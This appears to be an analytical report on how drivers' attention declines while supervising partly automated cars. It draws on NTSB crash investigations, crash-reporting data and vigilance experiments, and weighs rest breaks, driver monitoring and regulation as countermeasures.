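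In both crashes, the automation in effect failed silently. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles an hour, to avoid braking for road signs and bridges. The owner's manual didn't specifically mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, requires high certainty that there is a hazard, and it did not activate in either crash. In Philadelphia, the car requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second before impact, too late to help.

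The board blamed overreliance in both cases. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said at the hearing that drivers using such systems are much more likely than others to look at phones or screens, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. Her comparison, like the one in the recordings of everyday driving, is between automated and manual driving, not between the start and end of a drive. Prosecutors have charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was pending at the time of the hearing.

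### Earlier crashes involving Tesla and Uber cars

Distraction also explains the 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, where a Tesla left its lane and hit a crash barrier while its driver was playing a game on his phone. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, about 3.5 seconds before impact the car was near the middle of the gore, the wedge of paving between diverging lanes. The car gave no collision warning, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

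A Tesla hit a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California, in January 2018. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) records that the driver switched on Autopilot about halfway through a 30-mile commute, so it had been on for at most about 15 miles. He said he was drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and that a large vehicle ahead of him changed lanes just before the crash. If that vehicle had hidden the fire engine until then, even an attentive driver would have had less time to react.

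In the crashes at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran into a lorry that was crossing its path. In both cases, and in Culver City, the board inferred from the driver's failure to respond to an obvious hazard in time that he had disengaged from driving. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show when or why the driver stopped paying attention. A driver who saw the lorry but expected the car to brake, as many drivers in the Volvo experiments seem to have done, would leave much the same evidence, no braking and no steering, as one whose mind had wandered.

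Goldin's *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* reports that the board named the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance as the probable causes of the Williston crash. The board added that Tesla's design had allowed prolonged disengagement from driving. Prolonged disengagement can occur without a vigilance decrement, since a driver may stop watching the road in the first minute and never resume. To show a decrement, investigators would need evidence that the driver watched the road at first and then watched it less.

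The length of the drive fits a decline in attention better for the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and the automation was active at the time of the crash. Green cites a simulator study by Missy Cummings in which drivers on a dull four-lane road began to lose attention after 20 minutes on average, and some after only eight.

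But the operator had also driven the same route 72 times before. Green believes that this experience, together with boredom, made her stop watching. If the uneventful earlier runs were the main cause, she could have been just as inattentive in the second minute of this run. She was also looking away from the road, and accounts differ on whether she was doing a task for her job or watching television. The case is a poor guide to ordinary drivers because she was paid to test a system still in development.

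### Crashes per hour of automated driving

Investigators cannot tell from crashes alone whether the risk rises with time under automation, even if they know exactly how long the automation had been on before each crash. They also need to know how much automated driving happens at each duration. Suppose 100 crashes happen in ten million hours of automated driving, 60 of them after the automation has been on for ten minutes. If 60% of those hours also come after the tenth minute, the crash rate is the same before and after. The table shows how the result changes with the share of driving that comes after the tenth minute.

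| Share of automated driving after the tenth minute | Crashes per million hours, first ten minutes | Crashes per million hours, after that | Later rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.7 | 15 | 2.25 times as high |
| 60% | 10 | 10 | The same |
| 80% | 20 | 7.5 | Less than half as high |

Epidemiologists call the hours in such a calculation time at risk. To measure them, a researcher needs the length of each spell of automation, because counting spells can be misleading. If 80 of 100 spells last five minutes and the other 20 last 40 minutes, only a fifth of the spells run past the tenth minute, but they put half of the driving time, 600 of 1,200 minutes, after that point.

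Crash investigations also leave out drivers who notice a hazard when no crash follows. In San Antonio, a woman driving ahead of the Ford saw the stopped Honda and changed lanes. Her car had no cruise control, so she was controlling the speed herself. The board would have had no reason to interview her if nobody had hit the Honda. Drivers who avoid a crash after 40 minutes of automation are left out for the same reason.

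The investigated crashes are also far too few to show whether the crash rate rises with time under automation. Suppose half of all automated driving happened after the tenth minute and the crash rate was 50% higher then. A researcher would need about 200 crashes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The board investigates only a handful, and it doesn't choose them at random.

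A crash rate would still not measure drivers' attention directly. Suppose that in the first ten minutes the car misses one hazard every 100 hours and the driver overlooks a tenth of those, which gives one crash per 1,000 hours. Later, on a quieter stretch of highway, the car misses one hazard every 200 hours, but the driver overlooks a fifth of them. The crash rate is the same, although the driver overlooks twice the share of hazards. If the road became busier instead, the crash rate could rise with no change in attention.

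Researchers could partly solve this problem by comparing automated with manual driving on the same roads, after the same time at the wheel. They would also need to account for drivers who switch the automation off when they feel drowsy. If many do, those still using it after 40 minutes would be more alert than drivers in general.

### What US crash reporting provides

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, has collected reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems since July 2021. Carmakers must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash was serious enough, for example if someone died or an airbag deployed. The reports show that the automation was on at or shortly before the crash, but not how long it had been running.

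By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, which the NTSB puts at about 85% of the total, so there were roughly 2,900 in all. That would be enough to compare crashes early and late in a stretch of automated driving if each report included the time since the driver switched the automation on and researchers knew the hours of use in each period.

The reports would still be a biased sample. Nine carmakers had reported fewer than ten crashes each, and Ford had submitted 35 reports. Differences in the number of cars are unlikely to fully explain this, because 54% of the 2023 models from nine large carmakers other than Tesla had the lane-centring function that Level 2 requires. A more likely explanation is that Tesla's cars alert the company to crashes, which is how it learned of 83% of those it reported. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum,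 and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the board contacted it.

The bigger gap is the lack of data on how long drivers spend with automation switched on. In 2017, after the Williston crash, the board asked NHTSA to make carmakers report the miles driven under automation. Researchers could have used total miles to calculate an overall crash rate, though not to compare early with late driving. NHTSA did not require the reports, and in 2026 the board closed the request as unsatisfactorily answered. The board did not ask for mileage again in its six new recommendations.

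The board now wants cars to record when a Level 2 system is engaged and what alerts it gives. How much this would help here depends on how far back the record goes. A US rule amended in 2024 requires crash recorders to store 20 seconds of data instead of five, but it doesn't require data about the automation. Recorders in new European cars cover 30 seconds and include the state of driver-assistance systems. Thirty seconds is enough to show whether the automation was on at the crash, but not whether it had been on for one minute or forty. Storing the time the driver last switched it on would show how long it had been running.

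Insurance data have a similar limitation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. After accounting for other differences, it found no lower crash rate in the cars with Level 2. But the comparison includes all the hours when nobody was using the automation, so it can't show how risk changes during a drive.

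Carmakers could probably do the calculation themselves. One Ford programme records BlueCruise's status every second on highways where hands-free driving is allowed, which is the information needed to work out time at risk. But the programme was not designed to capture crashes, and it missed the last five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and the whole of the Philadelphia trip. Tesla may be better placed because it already detects most of its reported crashes remotely. It would need to combine those crashes with a record of every period of automated driving, including the many that ended safely.

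## Choosing measures against declining detection

Carmakers could limit how long drivers supervise, give them more to do, check their eyes and hands, or rely on them less. Rest breaks have good support from vigilance experiments, but those experiments used simple computer tasks, and the benefit may fade within half an hour. Cameras can detect drivers who look away or fall asleep, but not those who watch the road and fail to notice hazards. The safest choice is to build cars that miss fewer hazards, because that helps regardless of why drivers' detection declines.

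Which of the other measures will help depends on why detection declines. If watching the road wears out drivers' attention, they need rest, and extra tasks will make detection worse. If they are bored, a change of activity may work as well as a rest. Hemmerich and colleagues report evidence that vigilance suffers under both high and low demands, so a measure that helps on an empty highway could reduce vigilance in city traffic.

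### Rest breaks and limits on continuous use

Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour's rest. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested a break of less than two minutes. Students watched a small oval flash every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when it appeared 25 millimetres from the centre of the screen instead of 20. In the larger of two experiments, 521 students did this task for three and a half minutes, spent the next 1.76 minutes in one of five ways, and then resumed it. The table compares the periods just before and just after the interruption.

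| Activity during the interruption | Sensitivity (A′) before | Sensitivity after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | 557 ms | 545 ms |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 558 ms | 562 ms |
| Watching for a letter | 0.867 | 0.871 | 551 ms | 576 ms |
| Remembering positions | 0.863 | 0.853 | 545 ms | 563 ms |
| Carrying on with the task | 0.874 | 0.831 | 558 ms | 599 ms |

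Rest improved sensitivity, while continuing the task reduced it. In the first period, the whole sample had averaged an A′ of 0.900 and a response time of 505 milliseconds, so the rested students told the ovals apart about as well as at the start but still responded more slowly. Because A′ can fall when people only become more cautious, some of the recovery may have been a greater readiness to respond.

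The resting students saw a countdown to the end of their break. Helton and Russell argue that people who don't know when a break will end have to keep watching for it, so the break becomes another vigilance task. By this standard, drivers rest when they stop at a service area, but they might not be resting in a Level 3 car when a take-over request could come at any moment.

The researchers interpret the results as support for overload theory, which predicted that rest would help most, followed by remembering letters, then the other two tasks in either order, and finally carrying on. Only two of the 120 possible orders fit that prediction, so the probability of a match by chance is 1.7%. But boredom theory could also put rest first and carrying on last, since a rest interrupts the monotony. If those two positions are fixed, two of the six remaining orders fit, so the probability of a chance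 match rises to one in three and the result is much weaker evidence against boredom theory.

*Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* (Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues, 2016) found that people's responses slowed less if they rested or did a demanding visual task in the middle of a watch. People rated the visual task as harder than the watch but less boring. Detection accuracy was the same whether people rested, switched tasks or carried on, so the experiment supports using either kind of break to limit slowing, but not to reduce missed signals.

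The disagreement matters because the simplest limit for a car to enforce is on how long automation can run before the driver has to steer. That should help if boredom causes the decline, but if watching the road drains attention, manual driving gives little rest because the driver still has to watch. The study of film-watching drivers didn't test splitting up a long drive this way. Each change of control also gives the driver another chance to make a mistake.

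The timing of a break may matter more than the kind of break. In the 2019 stopped-car experiment, most of the decline in detection came between the first and second ten minutes. If real drivers follow the same pattern, which is an inference, a break after an hour comes too late to prevent most of the decline. The table shows a two-hour trip for a hypothetical driver who detects 88% of hazards in the first ten minutes after starting or resting, and 70% after that.

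| Breaks during two hours of supervision | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 71.5% |
| One, after an hour | 73% |
| Every 30 minutes | 76% |
| Every 20 minutes | 79% |
| Every 10 minutes | 88% |

One break after an hour raises detection by only 1.5 percentage points. Stopping every ten minutes would prevent the decline, but few people would use the automation if they had to stop that often.

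Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that every break fully restores detection. Ross, Russell and Helton (2014), in *Effects of breaks and goal switches on the vigilance decrement*, had people judge the lengths of lines. The first rest break reversed the fall in sensitivity, but the second did not. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, people were faster immediately after a 15-minute rest, but not by the end of the session. The review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* recommends that controllers take a break every two hours, but cites two studies in which the benefit lasted only for the first half-hour back at work.

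A fixed limit would also suit some drivers badly. Hemmerich and colleagues note an argument that the decrement is easier to see in group averages than in individuals. A 20-minute limit could interrupt a driver who is still watching well and come too late for one who stopped watching after five minutes.

### Duty limits for people who test automated cars

Companies that test automated cars on public roads employ safety drivers to supervise them. In 2012 and 2013, when the robotaxi company Waymo was still a Google project, Google employees who had not worked on the automated system supervised it on freeways after two hours of training. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues report in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* that every participant was clearly inattentive at some point, and some fell asleep at the wheel, although they knew the company was monitoring them.

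Incautious behaviour occurred in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes. This comparison exaggerates any decline, because a longer session allows more time for at least one lapse. But if the risk per minute had stayed constant, the long sessions would have had to last over nine times as long as the short ones to produce that difference, for example over 90 minutes compared with 10. Unless they were that long, people probably became more careless as a session went on. Growing trust may have contributed, since the effect was evident within two weeks of continued use.

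Waymo's current programme for its safety drivers has twenty measures, including vigilance checks during the drive, extra tasks and schedules that adapt to fatigue. Favaro and colleagues cite more than ten years of experience on the road in support of the programme, but that experience can't show the separate effect of each measure.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019), an industry group, published voluntary guidance for people who supervise Level 4 and Level 5 prototypes. Where applicable, it recommends time frames for active supervision and rest, based on research into human limits and developers' experience with their own systems. It also recommends at least two people in the car during early testing, so the driver can concentrate on safety. Companies should choose drivers who expect the car to fail, and a run of successful tests doesn't reduce the need to watch.

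The engineers' association SAE has since incorporated the consortium's guidance into *J3018* (2020), a recommended practice. According to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, SAE's guidelines cover how long backup drivers should work between breaks, and SAE expects two people in a car to keep each other attentive.

AVSC's guidance explicitly excludes cars at Levels 1 to 3. A trained employee supervising a prototype therefore has guidance on duty time and may have a colleague in the next seat, while someone who buys a Level 2 car can supervise it alone all day. A prototype probably needs more interventions than a Level 2 car, which justifies some of the difference. But fewer interventions make supervision duller, and AVSC warns that test drivers must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer.

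### Giving the driver something to do

Giving drivers extra activity is based on the assumption that they miss hazards because they have too little to do. The best evidence for this measure so far is the experiment in which a few spoken general-knowledge questions reduced the decline in detection.

Spoken traffic messages are a more practical option. In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024) tested them with 39 people in a simulator. The car controlled its own speed while the participants steered (Level 1 automation). Electronic signs above the road displayed messages, and participants had to take full control if a message required a lane change. They drove the route twice, for about 90 minutes in all. In one drive they could only read the signs, and in the other a recorded voice also read each message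 aloud before the text was legible.

With the recorded voice, participants responded correctly 158 metres before the sign on average, compared with 67 metres without it. At 110 kilometres an hour, that gives the driver about three extra seconds. Participants also became better at telling the important message from the others, with d′ rising from 3.54 to 3.80. Most of the extra distance comes from the recording starting 250 metres before the sign, so it doesn't show that the drivers were more alert.

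A second task tested alertness more directly. Participants had to brake when the car ahead slowed down, but ignore brief flashes of its brake lights. The voice had no significant effect on how fast or how well they responded. They almost never missed a real braking event in either drive, so there was hardly any room for improvement.

Pi-Ruano and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the messages helped maintain vigilance. Participants who had the voice in their first drive braked faster across both drives than those who had it in their second (1.8 seconds versus 2.15). Their alpha waves also didn't increase in the second drive, while the other group's did. The researchers suggest that the early messages had a lasting effect. But even before driving, the two groups differed in how prone they were to daydreaming, which could explain the faster braking. And the other group's alpha waves increased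 during the drive with the voice, so the messages did not prevent the increase.

The researchers compared whole drives, so they couldn't test whether the messages slowed a decline within a drive. Participants also passed about 50 signs per drive, more than one a minute, and messages on a real highway would be much rarer. A road authority can warn drivers only about hazards it knows of, such as roadworks, and not about a particular car's failure to detect a lorry.

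Level 3 automation lets drivers do tasks that require looking away from the road. In *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues gave 56 BMW employees two simulated Level 3 drives, each with a different task on a tablet in the centre console. They did a quiz in one drive, and in the other they watched letters that changed every 10 to 15 seconds and touched the screen whenever a "p" appeared. After 25 minutes, the car prompted them to take over because of an accident ahead or a sensor failure in a bend.

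Drivers grew sleepier and closed their eyes more during the letter task but not during the quiz. Their take-over times did not differ significantly between the two tasks. The times averaged 2.65 seconds after the letter task and 3.14 after the quiz with the accident ahead, and 2.47 and 2.31 with the sensor failure. The quiz kept drivers awake, but there is no sign that it helped them take over. Each average came from only about 28 drivers, and individual times varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a second in either direction.

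A tablet quiz would be dangerous at Level 2. Suppose a driver detects 70% of briefly visible hazards late in a drive. A quiz raises this to 80% while the driver is looking at the road, but takes the driver's eyes off the road for a tenth of the time. The overall rate is then 72%, so the distraction cancels most of the benefit. If the quiz takes the driver's eyes off the road for a fifth of the time, the overall rate is 64%, which is lower than without the quiz.

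Spoken tasks avoid this problem, but they can still distract drivers, as phone conversations do. Occasional, easy questions that don't require looking are the most promising version for Level 2, but they need a test with an actual silent failure. Drivers who are given no task may take up a more distracting one, since Favaro and colleagues note that tired drivers tend to seek stimulation in other tasks.

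### What driver monitoring catches

Driver monitoring relies on lost attention being visible in the driver's hands or eyes. A steering-wheel check detects either touch or the small force that a resting hand puts on the wheel. A gaze check uses a camera, usually with infrared light so that it works at night, to estimate where the driver is looking, and the car warns drivers who look away for too long. The same camera can measure eye closure, typically as the share of time the eyelids are mostly shut.

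| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | A driver who has let go | A driver who holds the wheel while reading a phone |
| Gaze direction | A long look at a screen | Frequent short looks, a phone held in front of the windscreen, daydreaming |
| Eye closure | Drowsiness and sleep | One brief closure, or daydreaming with open eyes |

Eye closure is a slow measure. If a car averages it over a minute, a three-second closure adds only five percentage points, but at 100 kilometres an hour the car travels 83 metres in those three seconds. Blink rate may give an earlier sign, because Jarosch and colleagues found that the drivers they studied first blinked more often and only later kept their eyes shut for longer. But people also blink more under stress, so a camera system that relies on blink rate could misclassify a tense driver as tired.

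A camera may also warn drowsy drivers who are missing few hazards, like those in the German simulator study. Passing a driver who may not respond to a hazard is a more dangerous error. A daydreaming driver can pass every check in the table, and so can one who is waiting for the car to brake, as many drivers on the Volvo test track seem to have been. Favaro and colleagues therefore argue that a test of engagement should include whether the driver understands the need to act, as well as gaze or hands on the wheel.

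Alerts can change where drivers look, but that may not be enough to prevent a crash. In the Volvo experiments, the 16 drivers who got reminders had no long lapses, yet five of them crashed. The reminders may have prevented other crashes, but the experiments couldn't test this because the car braked automatically for the drivers who got no reminders. In one of the BlueCruise crashes, the driver got an alert eight seconds before impact but didn't keep their eyes on the road.

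An experimenter could test whether alerts preserve detection by randomly assigning drivers to a car with or without them and staging a silent failure after either 10 or 40 minutes. If alerts counteract the decline, they should prevent more crashes at 40 minutes than at 10. If they prevent equally many at both times, they still help drivers, but not by counteracting the decline. Measuring gaze alone could make an alert system look successful when drivers have only learned to glance up often enough to avoid the next warning.

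### Leaving less for the driver to notice

With shared steering, the driver keeps steering while the car adds a gentle force to the wheel. The measure is based on the assumption that drivers stop watching because they have stopped acting, and the evidence for it is indirect. In Pi-Ruano and colleagues' study, drivers had to steer and responded to nearly all braking events in two long drives, but the brake lights stayed on until they reacted, which made the events hard to miss. In the Texas Tech comparison, manual drivers also detected fewer hazards over time, so steering evidently doesn't prevent the decline. Shared steering could also fail if the car does so much of the steering that the driver just rests a hand on the wheel.

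Automatic emergency braking doesn't depend on the driver noticing the hazard. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said at the March 2026 hearing that such systems have proved effective at reducing traffic deaths, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. She contrasted them with hands-free driving, which she called mainly a convenience. A collision warning still depends on the driver to respond, but it can regain the attention of someone whose mind has wandered.

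Neither helps with a hazard that the car doesn't detect or is designed to ignore. Better sensors also make failures rarer, and people are more likely to miss rare events. Suppose a car misses ten hazards in 1,000 hours and the driver catches eight of them, which leaves two crashes. An improved car misses only two hazards in the same time, but the driver has become less watchful and catches just one, so there is one crash. Even a driver who missed both would crash no more often than before. In this example, better sensors could increase crashes only if drivers also began to use the automation in more dangerous places or for many more hours.

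Level 3 automation frees the driver from watching the road, but some executives and experts quoted in a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE consider handing control back and forth between car and driver unworkable or unsafe. Developing a Level 3 highway system costs up to $1.5 billion, according to a McKinsey survey cited in the report, about double the cost of a Level 2 system that works on city streets. A carmaker can therefore save money by having the driver keep watching the road.

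The law professor Bryant Walker Smith prefers Level 4 cars that can operate in a wide enough range of conditions to be useful. Waymo also chose Level 4 after its early tests, partly because of how its employees had behaved as supervisors. Level 4 removes the problem of declining watchfulness during the trip, but only where such a car can operate, and it doesn't help drivers of the Level 2 cars already on the road.

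### The rules in late 2026

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, requires cars with Level 2 systems in countries that apply it to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to give increasingly urgent warnings if not. Euro NCAP, the European organisation that publishes car safety ratings, takes driver engagement into account when it grades assisted driving. Both concern what the driver is doing at the moment, and neither limits how long a driver who keeps passing the checks can go on supervising without a break.

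In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved new rules for automated-driving systems, according to Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026). The industry normally uses that term for Level 3 and above, so the rules probably don't change much for drivers who supervise. According to the same report, a Swedish authority recommended voting against a Europe-wide rollout of Tesla's supervised system unless Tesla stops it from exceeding speed limits. That objection is about speeding and doesn't address how long a driver can keep watching the car.

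The survey in the headline covered more than 1,000 transport specialists, of whom 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. Two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. A brake manufacturer paid for the survey, which collected opinions rather than measuring how drivers perform. Clearer advertising could still reduce misplaced trust, which a break or camera alert is unlikely to correct.

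The United States has no clear government standards for these systems, so they can vary greatly between carmakers, as the NTSB's vice chair, Michael Graham, said at the March hearing. The board can only make recommendations. It wants cars to record Level 2 use, but that would not limit how long drivers supervise the automation.

A rule based on how long the automation has been running would need little new equipment, since the car already registers when the driver switches it on. After, say, 15 minutes, the car could allow only shorter glances away from the road, or suggest a stop. The evidence doesn't yet justify a particular number of minutes. If the clock restarted whenever the automation went off, a driver could evade the rule by tapping the brake.
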